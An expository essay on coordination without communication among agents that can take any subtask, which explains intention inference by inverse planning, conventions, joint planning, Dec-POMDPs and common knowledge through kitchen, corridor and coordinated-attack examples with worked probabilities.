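# Does modelling teammates' intentions improve coordination without communication when any agent can take any task?

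## The question, and the terms needed to state it

Coordination without communication is the problem agents face when they share a goal, depend on one another's actions and cannot exchange messages. The agents may be people, robots or computer programs. For example, two cooks may have to make and serve onion soup together without speaking or gesturing. Either can chop, cook or serve, and nobody has assigned them roles. If both go to fetch the same onion, one of them wastes the trip. When the soup is ready, each may leave it for the other to serve, so nobody serves it.

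Leaving a job to a teammate who isn't doing it is easier to overlook than doing the job twice, because a cook who keeps out of the way looks like a good teammate. This seems to have happened in a study by Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026). *Observe, Share, or Predict?* gave household chores in a simulated home to pairs of language-model agents, and in half of the runs made each agent predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. With prediction, the pairs mostly did less unnecessary work but completed fewer tasks. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that agents acted on wrong predictions and left subtasks undone as "already handled". They also distinguish collaboration from coordination. Collaboration is the joint pursuit of a task and is measured by the outcome. Coordination is how agents manage the dependencies between their actions, by dividing up the work, timing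 it and not duplicating it. A team of individually fast cooks can therefore collaborate successfully while coordinating badly.

### Who does what

A *subtask* is one step of the shared job, such as chopping an onion, with conditions for when it can start and when it is done. These conditions usually leave the order of subtasks partly open. In the salad recipe from *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the simulated cooks must first chop the tomato and the lettuce. They can then combine the two and plate them, plate the lettuce and add the tomato, or plate the tomato and add the lettuce. All three orders work, provided both cooks follow the same one.

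Under *fluid task allocation*, no subtask is assigned in advance, and any agent may take any subtask at any time. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (2025), by a group at Bielefeld University, contrasts this with surgery and military operations, where everyone knows their own role. At home, responsibilities change when a pot boils over or a friend needs help.

An *allocation* specifies which subtask each agent is doing. With two cooks and two open subtasks, there are four allocations: Ann chops and Bob cooks, Bob chops and Ann cooks, both chop, or both cook. With three cooks and five open subtasks, there are 5³ = 125. Putting two cooks on the same subtask can be wasteful, but it is sometimes necessary. For example, if a counter divides the room, with the tomatoes on one side and the knife on the other, nobody can chop a tomato alone.

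The agents have a *shared reward*, meaning that each receives in full whatever the team earns. Their interests therefore coincide, and game theorists call this a pure coordination problem. Several joint plans may be equally good, so the difficulty is for each agent to choose the same plan as its partner. A *convention*, which is a rule shared in advance such as "whoever stands on the left chops", would solve this. Without one, the agents must work out who does what during the task.

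An *intention model* is an agent's explicit representation of which subtask another agent is pursuing. A *planner without an intention model* chooses its actions from the state of the world alone. It may use a teammate's position to steer around them, but it doesn't estimate what the teammate is trying to do. The simplest such planner in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which they call Greedy, pursues whichever subtask it can finish soonest.

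### The cooking games

Most of the experiments use research versions of *Overcooked*, a 2016 video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the best-known version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The kitchen is a grid, and at each timestep a cook moves one square, waits, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it, and every player then receives 20 points. The five floor plans pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks bump into each other, and another separates them so that neither can make soup alone. Wang and colleagues wrote a version with knives, plates and salads. In both versions every cook can see the whole kitchen but not what its teammate intends. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler,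 Ellis and colleagues (2025) narrowed each cook's view and showed some information, such as the recipe, to only one cook. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still describes the 2019 version as "one of the most widely used" benchmarks for coordination with new partners.

### Reading an intention from a movement

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute intentions, beliefs and knowledge to others and to use them to predict their behaviour. The term comes from *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Premack and Woodruff, 1978), which describes an individual that "imputes mental states to himself and others". An intention model covers only a small part of this ability. In a kitchen that everyone can see in full, cooks will rarely have false beliefs about where the onions are, so the main thing left to infer is the other cook's current aim.

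The usual method for inferring a teammate's intention is *inverse planning*. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) set it out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand one another's actions. Planning means finding actions that would achieve a goal, and inverse planning reverses this by inferring which goal would make the observed actions sensible.

Suppose the onions are at the left end of a corridor, the plates are at the right end, and a teammate stands in the middle. Before she moves, an observer gives each target a probability of 0.5. The observer also assumes that people mostly walk towards what they want: she steps towards her own target with probability 0.9 and towards the other one with probability 0.1. She steps left. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each intention by the probability of the observed step under that intention, and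 then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(onions | left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If she steps left again, the observer starts from 0.9 instead of 0.5:

P(onions | left, left) = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

Each step to the left multiplies the odds that she is going for the onions by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1 to 81:1, and a step back to the right divides them by nine. Two steps left are therefore enough for near certainty. How quickly the belief changes depends on the floor plan. If the onions and the plates were both to the left, a step left would be equally probable under either intention, and the belief would stay at 50:50 however far left she walked.

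The 0.9 comes from a model of planning. Wang and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the reward the teammate can expect if she takes that action while pursuing a given subtask, and β reflects how close to optimal the observer assumes she is. If every step costs one point, a cook who wants onions is two points better off stepping left than stepping right. The odds that she steps left are then exp(2β) to 1, so odds of 9:1 correspond to a β of about 1.1. At β = 0 the observer assumes she moves at random and learns nothing from watching her. With a very large β, a single step makes the observer nearly certain of her subtask, even if she was only making way for somebody. The inference can be no better than the assumption that the partner behaves sensibly, and the observer will misread a partner who wanders or has some other plan just as confidently.

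### Reasoning about the other's reasoning

The teammate may also be predicting what the agent will do, and the *order* of theory of mind is how deeply these predictions are nested. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines it step by step. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes an order-0 partner, predicts what that partner will do and picks the action that fits best. An order-2 agent assumes an order-1 partner. Reasoning at a higher order does not guarantee that the agents' actions will fit together better. In the paper's example, two drivers meet head-on on a narrow road, both reason at order 1, and crash because they swerve to the same side. The soup can be left in the pot for the same reason, if each cook assumes the other is an order-0 agent who will serve it.

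Two terms describe what agents know about one another's knowledge. A fact is *mutual knowledge* when everyone knows it, though they may not know that the others do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The instructor's lateness becomes common knowledge once a student says it aloud. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people infer common knowledge from an event they openly witness together, without reasoning through each level. If one cook picks up the knife while both cooks can see each other, the effect is close to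 that of an announcement.

### How the experiments measure coordination

The most common measure is the team's *score*. Carroll and colleagues count the points a team earns in 400 timesteps, with each soup worth 20. Other experiments record the *time to finish* a fixed job. Wang and colleagues stop a run after 100 timesteps, and Mu and colleagues enter the maximum time for every failed run, so an average close to the limit can mean that teams were slow or that they never finished. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the share of subtasks completed.

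Neither measure isolates coordination. Carroll and colleagues note that when mixed teams of people and AI players do well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, the AI players' individual skill may explain more of the result than teamwork does. Measures of duplicated work come closer. Szlatincsán and colleagues use "extraneous effort", the ratio of unnecessary rearrangements of objects to all actions. Wang and colleagues count "shuffles", actions that undo the action before, such as stepping left and then right, which reflect dithering more than duplication. Both measures can improve when teammates leave too much to each other, so they need to be read alongside the score. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* adds a measure of how evenly partners share the work within each task, from 0 if each task has a single owner to 1 if two partners split every subtask equally. It also measures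 how often a job passes from one partner to another.

It also matters whom an agent plays with. In *self-play*, researchers test an agent with copies of itself or with the partner it trained with. In *cross-play*, they test it with agents built or trained separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends cross-play as a cheap substitute for a trial with people. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes between separate partners trained by the same method with a different random seed and those trained by different methods. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the general case of working with partners without having trained or agreed on anything with them.

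The difference between the two scores can be large. On one of the five floor plans, Gessler and colleagues found that ten separately trained agents averaged 163 points in self-play and 59 in cross-play. Much of the gap arose because a stranger's habits put the agents into situations they had never met, so the gap does not by itself show that they could not read strangers' intentions. The researchers collected kitchen situations from games between different agents and used them as starting points for training, in which each agent still played only with itself. This reduced the gap from 104 points to 44.

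### The claim

In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) expected agents with an explicit theory of mind (ToM) to be "significantly better partners than optimal planners with no ToM" when any agent can do any of the tasks and nobody can communicate. They set aside the option of drilling a procedure beforehand, as fire brigades and high-end restaurants do.

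Their illustration is again a kitchen. Bob stands closest to the vegetables, and everyone can work out that he would reach them first. When he starts walking towards them, the others take this as confirmation, and Bob knows that they know. The others turn to other jobs without anyone speaking. Lim and colleagues tested the idea with simulated cooks and with people, and reported that it held. The conclusions such a result supports depend on which planner the agents beat, which partners they worked with, and which part of the model produced the improvement. The claim does not distinguish between these factors.

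"Optimal" can describe very different planners. The optimal planner in Lim and colleagues' comparison weighs the value of each subtask against how far it must walk to get there, which is a sensible policy for a cook working alone. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that computes the best joint plan for both cooks, carries out the first action of its own half, and replans after seeing what the other cook did. It has no intention model either, since it assumes what its partner will do instead of estimating it, but it does divide the work. An agent that beats the first planner may do so only because it takes the second cook into account, which a joint planner does without inferring intentions.

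The joint planner did very well with a copy of itself and far worse with a program that imitated human play. Carroll and colleagues describe an example of poor coordination. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the best plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to deliver the soup. The agent expects the person to follow this plan and goes for a plate, but the person is probably going for one too. An intention model could help a great deal here but make no difference between two copies of the joint planner. It might even do harm when the partners also infer intentions and give way.

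In Bob's story, a cook could act on the fact that Bob is nearest with no idea of what he wants. Bob's first steps are evidence of his intention, and using them takes inverse planning. "Bob knows that they know" is a claim about nested knowledge, which Lim and colleagues' agents do not represent because they reason at order 1. Those agents combine the inference with a *yielding rule* for when an agent should leave a subtask to a teammate. An agent gives up a subtask if it believes a teammate is pursuing the same one and that teammate is closer. A higher team score could come from the inference, the rule, or the two together. There can also be a *belief-action gap*, in which an agent estimates its partner's current task correctly but acts as if it had not. Separating these possibilities requires agents that have some of the parts and lack others. One example is the agent Wang and colleagues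 call Fixed Beliefs, which starts with the same guesses about the allocation as their full model but never revises them.

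## When planning alone is enough: the theory of coordination

Agents can coordinate perfectly without estimating their teammates' intentions if they all work from the same plan for the whole team. The usual model for this is the *multi-agent Markov decision process*, which Boutilier (1996) used in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* to describe agents that share one utility function.

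The model consists of a set of agents, a set of states, the actions open to each agent, a table of transition probabilities and a reward function. In a kitchen, a state records where every cook stands and what has happened to every onion and plate. All the agents see the state, and each picks an action. Their choices together form a *joint action*, which determines the team's reward and the probability of each next state. The value of joint action a in state s is the reward it brings now plus the expected value of what follows:

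Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the Q of the best joint action in s′. A planner computes these values backwards from the end of the job. A *jointly optimal plan* picks the joint action with the highest Q in every state. An agent finds an *individually optimal plan* by doing the same calculation without including the other agents.

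### A corridor with two subtasks

A corridor with squares numbered 0 to 7 illustrates the difference. Subtask X is at square 0 and subtask Y is at square 7. Agent A starts at square 2 and agent B at square 3. They move one square per step, can pass each other, and complete a subtask by reaching its square. The team wants to finish both subtasks as early as possible.

X is the nearest subtask for both agents, so two individual planners both walk left. A reaches X at step 2, when B is at square 1. B then walks six squares to Y, arriving at step 8. If B instead takes A's first step as a sign that A is going to X, it turns round at square 2 and reaches Y at step 6. In the jointly optimal plan, A goes to X and B goes to Y from the start, and both subtasks are done by step 4.

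Making the corridor ten times as long, with A at 20, B at 30 and Y at 70, changes the picture:

| How the agents choose | Finish, short corridor | Finish, long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Each goes to its nearest subtask | 8 | 80 |
| B turns round after A's first step | 6 | 42 |
| Both follow the best joint plan | 4 | 40 |

In the long corridor, individual planners do worse than the joint plan, but reading A's intention closes nearly all of the gap. A small gap remains because B must watch A move before it can learn A's intention.

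Joint planning can require a lot of computation, however. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and six have 15,625. Bertsekas (2020), in *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the computation by improving the plan for one agent at a time, in a fixed order, with each agent's choice taking account of the choices before it. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of agents. But the resulting plan may be only *agent-by-agent optimal*, which means that no agent could improve it by changing its own part alone. Sending A to Y and B to X is such a plan. It finishes at step 5, one step late, but if either agent switched alone, both would walk to the same end.

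### Several best plans

In the corridor, one division of labour is better than the other by a step, so two joint planners will always agree on which to follow, but they may disagree when the options are tied. Mu and colleagues use a game in which two agents choose between A and B at the same moment. They receive 5 points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. A flawless planner will find both optimal joint actions, but each agent controls only its own choice, and they score nothing if one agent follows the first joint action while the other follows the second. Two identical planners that settle ties alphabetically will both choose A in every round and never score.

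This is Boutilier's coordination problem. Better planning does not help, since each agent has already computed everything there is to compute about the task. The agents need a reason to favour the same one of the equally good plans, and a convention provides it. If the agents are numbered, they can earn full points in every round by following the rule "the lower number takes A". They don't have to estimate anyone's intentions to apply the rule, though each must be able to count on the other to know and follow it.

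Boutilier's 1996 paper covers conventions that a designer imposes and conventions that the agents learn. It breaks the problem up so that agents can settle each state where a tie occurs separately. A simple way to learn a convention in the matching game is for each agent to choose at random until the two choices differ, and then keep its choice permanently. Each random round succeeds with probability one half, so on average the pair fails once, losing 5 points per agent, before it succeeds. Neither agent models the other, but both must use the same learning rule.

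The possibility of failure also affects which situations are worth entering. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier (1999) shows that coordination problems make it hard to say what a state is worth. Suppose one job brings 10 points if two agents break a tie successfully and nothing otherwise, while a safe job brings 6. An ordinary planner values the tied job at 10 because it assumes that the team will carry out an optimal joint action. Agents that choose at random can expect only 5, so they should take the safe job if they face the choice once. If they face it ten times and can repeat whatever worked, they can expect about 90 points from the tied job and 60 from the safe one. Boutilier's method adds the state of the coordination mechanism, such as whether the agents have already settled the tie, to the state of the world. The agents can then weigh the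 long-run consequences of failing to coordinate when deciding whether to enter a coordination problem.

Once the agents share a plan and a rule for breaking ties, each can calculate its teammate's next action from the state alone. An agent learns nothing more by watching its teammate move, because it already knows the plan it would be trying to infer.

### What an intention model is worth

The corridor gives a rough estimate of the expected gain from an intention model, which is about p × w steps. Here p is the probability that two agents without a shared plan head for the same subtask, and w is the number of steps they save by noticing the clash early.

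In the corridor, every step that B takes towards X costs two, one to go and one to come back. Without an intention model, B keeps walking until A completes X, which takes d steps. With one, B turns after the k steps it needs to recognise where A is going. The saving is therefore

w = 2(d − k)

With d = 2 and k = 1, the saving is 2 steps. In the long corridor, d is 20 and the saving is 38 steps. If B waits for a second step to be more certain of A's aim, it still saves 36. When A is only one step from X, the saving is zero, because A finishes the subtask as soon as B infers A's aim.

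An intention model should therefore help more when subtasks are far apart or take long to complete, and help little in a kitchen where everything is two squares away. It should not help at all where a shared convention already prevents clashes, because p is then zero. Without a convention, p can be large. For example, agents that start on random squares and each go to the nearer end will choose the same end half the time.

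The estimate leaves out mistakes. In the long corridor, A might step left only to make way and then stand still. B, having left X to A, would reach Y at step 42, see that X was still undone and walk the whole corridor to do it, finishing at step 112. A planner that ignored A would have finished both subtasks by step 100. If q is the probability of wrongly giving up a subtask and c is the number of steps the error adds, the net gain is closer to p × w − q × c. Here the error added only 12 steps because B went back. If both agents keep waiting for each other, the delay has no limit.

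The formula also counts only duplicated trips, but accurately predicting a teammate's path can prevent collisions in a narrow passage even when the two agents are doing different subtasks.

### Partners who do not share the convention

Conventions work inside a team because somebody has arranged them. In a talk on *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone (2010) listed the usual arrangements: people practise together, robots get common protocols, and a team may have a "locker room agreement" on what to do in given situations. In the paper behind the talk, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) consider what an agent should do without such arrangements. Their opening example is a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help. One should call an ambulance, another should check the victim's breathing, and another should look for a doctor. They share a goal,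 but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may have no common language.

Two conventions can fail when agents from different teams meet, even if each works well within its own team. Suppose A comes from a team where the agent on the left takes the subtask on the left, and B comes from a team where the agent on the right chooses first and takes whatever is nearest. In the short corridor, a pair from A's team finishes at step 4 and a pair from B's team at step 5. But when A and B meet, their rules send them both to X, and they finish at step 8, as if they had no conventions. If they exchange rules, both go to Y and finish at step 10. In that case an intention model would help more than the formula suggests. If A recognised after one step that B was heading for Y, it could turn round and reach X at step 4, when B reached Y, so the detour would not delay the team.

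Carroll and colleagues' joint planner had the same problem when paired with the program that imitated people. It carried out its half of a plan that its partner was not following.

Stone and colleagues propose a test for a good ad hoc teammate. An experimenter draws a task from a range of tasks and a competent team from a pool of teammates, then replaces one random member with the candidate. A second candidate is tested in the same place on the same team. After many draws, the experimenter compares the two candidates' total scores. The result holds only for that range of tasks and that pool of teammates. A candidate that follows the pool's most common convention could win without inferring anything, so a high score is evidence for an intention model only if the pool contains partners with different habits.

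Knowing how a partner makes decisions can also matter when there is no clash to avoid. In an example by Stone and Kraus that the paper describes, two players take turns pulling the arms of a gambling machine and share the winnings. The teacher knows what each of three arms pays on average. The learner can reach only the two worse arms and always pulls the one that has paid best so far. Alone, the teacher would always pull the best arm. With the learner present, it may do better to pull a worse one to show the learner which of its two arms to prefer. The teacher knows the learner's decision rule from the start, so it gains from planning around that rule without having to infer anything. Experiments can easily confuse this gain with the benefit of reading intentions.

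### When the agents see different things

So far, every agent could see the whole state. Agreeing on a plan becomes much harder when each agent has its own view. *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts* (Doshi, 2012) treats the two main frameworks for such problems as complementary. In one, somebody computes a plan for the whole team in advance, while in the other, each agent plans for itself and keeps models of the others.

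The *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP) is the framework for plans made in advance. Each agent receives private observations, and its part of the plan specifies its action after every sequence of observations it might receive. The designer works out all the parts together and gives them to the agents before they start. The agents need no intention models, because the designer has already accounted for how each one will respond to whatever it observes.

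The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible observations per step, an agent that acts four times needs an instruction for 15 different histories, counting the empty one at the start. If it has five actions to choose from, there are 5¹⁵ (about 30 billion) possible plans for one agent and about 10²¹ for a pair. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that with two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. A Markov decision process in which the decision-maker sees the full state can be solved in polynomial time.

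The proof uses a game in which two agents each see one position on a large grid and must name a tile to go there. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling, for instance if neighbouring tiles do not match. Because neither agent knows which position the other has seen, they must agree on a tiling of the entire grid beforehand to be sure of avoiding the penalty. On a grid 1,024 squares wide, the game lasts about 40 steps, but this convention has to cover more than a million positions.

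Some restrictions make advance planning computationally easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem's complexity drops to NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the full state and no agent's actions affect what another can do or see. Cooks who share onions, plates and floor space do not meet the second condition.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes the *interactive POMDP*, in which an agent plans for itself while keeping probabilities for the state of the world and for a set of models of the other agent. A model can be as simple as "every action is equally likely", or it can describe an agent that chooses sensibly given its beliefs and preferences. After each step, the agent works out what the other would have done under each model and raises the probability of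 the models that fit what it observed. It also updates the beliefs inside each model to reflect what the other agent is likely to have seen. Inverse planning can skip this step in a fully visible kitchen.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the benefit of modelling another agent with two agents facing two doors. An agent loses 100 points if it opens the door with a tiger behind it and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen for the tiger's growl, which loses it one point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. An agent that treats the other as random noise must discount all earlier growls a little, whatever the other has done. An agent with a model of the other can estimate when the other is likely to open a door and combine that estimate with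 any creak it hears from the doors. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that plans using such models were never worse than plans that treated the other agent as noise, and were usually better.

The computation required grows with the depth of reasoning. An order-0 agent solves a single planning problem. If each order considers up to M models, an agent of order l must solve on the order of M^l such problems. With ten models per order, that is about 100 problems at order 2 and 1,000 at order 3, each of them already hard. With unlimited nesting, an agent can only approximate the optimal plan, never compute it exactly. Two agents planning this way are also not guaranteed to choose compatible plans, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open whether their separate plans lead to an equilibrium. An interactive POMDP doesn't need the prior agreement that a Dec-POMDP requires, but it also doesn't guarantee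 that the team's plan is the best one.

### Discounting what a teammate will probably do

Some approximations need less computation than these frameworks but, unlike a planner that ignores its teammates, still take teammates into account. *Effective Approximations for Multi-Robot Coordination in Spatially Distributed Tasks* (Claes, Robbel and colleagues, 2015) considers robots that clean a building where dirt keeps appearing. Every robot sees where the dirt and the other robots are. It first works out what each teammate would do if it were alone in the building, allowing for some randomness. It uses this to predict the probability that a teammate will be at each location at each future step. It then lowers the value of the locations that others will probably reach, and plans its own route.

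In one example, two dirty squares are initially worth about 250 points each to a robot. The robot gives its teammate's predicted presence a weight of 0.73 at the first square and 0.21 at the second. Discounting lowers their values to about 238 and 245, so the robot prefers the second square, which its teammate is less likely to clean.

Claes and colleagues also limited each robot's planning to the four nearest dirty squares. An exact plan for six robots in their office map would involve about 6 × 10³⁰ states, while each robot's simplified problem has about a thousand. On grids small enough to solve exactly, robots that ignored one another earned 93% of the optimum with two robots and 95% with three. With discounting, they earned 98% and 97%. The gains are small, but a needless trip on a grid three squares wide wastes only a step or two. On all six larger maps, the robots that ignored one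 another did worst. Those maps were too large to compute the optimum, so Claes and colleagues compared the discounting robots with a generous upper limit, calculated as if robots could jump straight to the next task. The discounting robots reached between 70% and 88% of that limit.

These robots predict their teammates' behaviour, and Claes and colleagues describe the method as a special case of an interactive POMDP at order 1. The robots base each prediction on a teammate's current position and keep no record of how it got there. This helps at first in the corridor, because B would predict that A will go to X and would walk to Y at once, finishing at step 4 without having to watch A move. The method does badly when a partner's habits differ from the assumed ones. If A sets off for Y in the long corridor, B will keep predicting that X is the more likely target until A has walked 15 squares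 and reached the middle. With inverse planning, B would usually recognise A's target after two or three steps.

Even with these predictions, the robots need a convention, because two identical robots on the same square make the same prediction about each other, compute the same values and make the same move. Claes and colleagues solved this by having the robot with the lowest identity number take the best action, the next take the second best, and so on.

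Discounting also assumes that one robot is enough for each job. Wang and colleagues note that it gives agents no way to work together on a subtask, as two cooks sometimes must. Some subtasks in their kitchens also have no fixed location. A cook can bring the tomato to the plate or the plate to the tomato, so a teammate's position may reveal little about which subtask it is doing.

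## Knowing that others know who is doing what: the theory of mutual knowledge

Lim and colleagues illustrate their claim with a story about Bob and the vegetables, which ends with Bob knowing that the other cooks know which job he is taking. The others need to know what Bob is doing before they can safely turn to something else. It is less clear what Bob gains from knowing that they know, since he was going to fetch the vegetables anyway. Whether a team needs this second layer of knowledge, or further layers, depends on the job and on how serious a mistake would be.

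### The ladder of knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines the layers of knowledge for any group of people or computers. Let φ be the fact that Bob is taking the vegetables.

- Kφ, with a name attached to the K, means that one particular cook knows φ.
- Eφ means that everyone knows φ.
- E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and E³φ adds another "everyone knows that".
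- Cφ, common knowledge, means that Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and all the higher levels hold.

In Bob's story, E²φ holds if only Ann and Bob are in the kitchen, because Ann knows what Bob is doing, Bob knows that she knows, and both take for granted that Bob knows what he himself is doing. E³φ also requires Ann to know that Bob knows that she knows. If she watched him from behind, he may not know that she saw him, in which case only Eφ holds.

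Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that one extra level of mutual knowledge can matter. Alice and Bob are children with muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. They answer simultaneously, and both say no the first time. The second time, both say yes, because each reasons that the other would have said yes at once after seeing a clean forehead.

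The father told Alice and Bob that at least one of them was muddy, which both could already see. Before he spoke, however, Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud, so she did not know that Bob knew. The announcement took them from everyone knowing the fact (E) to everyone knowing that everyone knew it (E²), which was enough to solve the puzzle. With k muddy children, the puzzle requires at least level k. Telling each child the same thing privately would not have helped.

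### When no number of levels is enough

In the *coordinated attack problem*, no level of knowledge short of common knowledge is enough for two generals to coordinate. They are camped on opposite hills and win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. B receives it, but A doesn't know that, so B sends a confirmation. B then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each message delivered adds one level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

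Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can never attack. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack only together, the other must attack even if the last message never came. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which is a contradiction. The number can't be zero, because then B would not have heard of the plan.

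Halpern and Moses also prove that whenever generals following a correct protocol attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking, and that messages that may get lost can't create common knowledge. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, state the general conclusion that common knowledge is a condition for "perfect co-ordination". Cooks rarely need perfect co-ordination, because a cook who reaches the stove alone loses far less than a general who attacks alone. Halpern and Moses note that the generals could achieve a weaker guarantee, under which the second general very probably attacks if the first does.

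*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even a long exchange of messages is not always a close substitute for common knowledge. Two players must choose between plans A and B, and only the first learns which is right that day. Suppose, for illustration, that both players earn 10 if they both choose the right plan, a player who chooses B alone loses 20, and all other payoffs are zero. B is right on 99 days in 100. On those days the first player's computer sends a message, the second player's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of going missing, which ends the exchange.

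If the second player receives nothing, either it is an A day (probability 0.01) or it is a B day and the message went missing (probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The A day is slightly more likely, at 50.25%. The first player has no reason to choose B on an A day, so the second player would lose about 5 points on average by choosing B, and therefore chooses A.

Suppose the first player knows it is a B day but has received no confirmation. Either the message or the confirmation was lost, with the same odds as before. It is slightly more likely that the second player has heard nothing and will choose A, so the first player chooses A too. The same argument applies however many messages a player has received. On a typical B day, the computers exchange about a hundred messages and both players still choose the wrong plan.

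The players earn 0.1 points a day on average. With no information, they could both choose B every day and earn 9.9. The argument assumes that the players follow every step of the reasoning. Testing whether real players do requires experiments that vary what people know about each other's knowledge.

### Replacing certainty with probability

These results make coordination look nearly impossible because they demand too much certainty, or because some doubt remains at every level. *Common p-belief* measures how much certainty is enough. An agent p-believes a fact if it assigns the fact a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced the idea, and *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) describes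 their shortcut for checking all the levels at once. It is enough to find an event such that, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes both that it has happened and that the fact is true.

Suppose Ann picks up the only knife, and any cook who glances up at that moment sees the whole room. Each cook who glances up assigns probability 0.9 to the other having glanced up too, so the event "both glanced up" has the required property at p = 0.9. Whenever it happens, both cooks know that Ann has the knife, so this fact is common 0.9-belief, without either cook having to work through the levels of belief.

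In the mail game, choosing B is worthwhile if the other player will choose it too with probability at least 2/3. The players could therefore safely choose B if it were common 2/3-belief that B is right. It never is, because a player always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other's count of messages stopped one step earlier. Morris analyses a pattern of information with this structure and finds that the fact is never common p-belief for any p of at least 1/2. Without the information, it would be common 0.99-belief with the numbers above. More information can therefore make coordination harder when each agent receives a different part of it.

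Common p-belief requires each agent to believe that *both* believe the fact. A weaker condition, *iterated p-belief*, requires only the alternating chain in which Ann believes the fact, Ann believes that Bob believes it, Ann believes that Bob believes that she believes it, and so on. This chain can hold where common belief fails, because two statements can each be 90% likely while their combination is only 80% likely. Morris constructs cases where a fact is almost always iterated p-belief, for p arbitrarily close to 1, but is never common belief even at a level just above one half.

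### How sure an agent has to be

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose agents A and B have two subtasks, X and Y, and the team earns the following points:

| | B takes X | B takes Y |
|---|---|---|
| A takes X | 4 | 10 |
| A takes Y | 8 | 2 |

The agents do best if A takes X and B takes Y. Let q be the probability A assigns to B taking Y. A's expected payoff is 10q + 4(1 − q) from X and 2q + 8(1 − q) from Y. X is at least as good when 12q ≥ 4, so A should stay with X if q is at least 1/3. A needs fairly little confidence that B will take Y, because the worst outcome is for both to take Y.

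Now suppose A has taken a visible step towards X but doesn't know whether B was looking. If B saw the step, B will take Y with probability 0.9. If not, B will probably go to X itself and will take Y with probability only 0.2. Let s be the probability A gives to B having seen. Then

q = 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.7s

q reaches 1/3 when s is about 0.19, so A should carry on with X unless it is more than 80% sure that B missed the step. If A thinks the chances are even, q is 0.55 and A still carries on with X. B doesn't have to wonder whether A noticed it looking, since A will take X either way.

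This changes when a clash is worse for the team. If both agents go to X and collide, losing the team 20 points instead of earning 4, A's threshold for q rises from 1/3 to about 0.78, and s must be at least 0.83. If A thinks the chances are even, it should now give up X and go to Y. B therefore has to estimate whether A noticed B looking, which is a belief about A's belief about what B saw.

Knowing that the others know who is doing what helps Bob if he would otherwise abandon the vegetables. When duplicated work would waste only a few steps, he can usually carry on without that knowledge.

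### Actions in full view

Halpern and Moses adopt an account by the psychologists Clark and Marshall of how people come to have common knowledge. It can come from belonging to the same community, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means, or from being present together when something happens. Formally, both work because a fact that everyone knows whenever it holds is also common knowledge whenever it holds. Picking up the knife when both cooks are in plain sight of each other can therefore replace a message, because each cook sees the knife, sees the other, and sees that the other can see.

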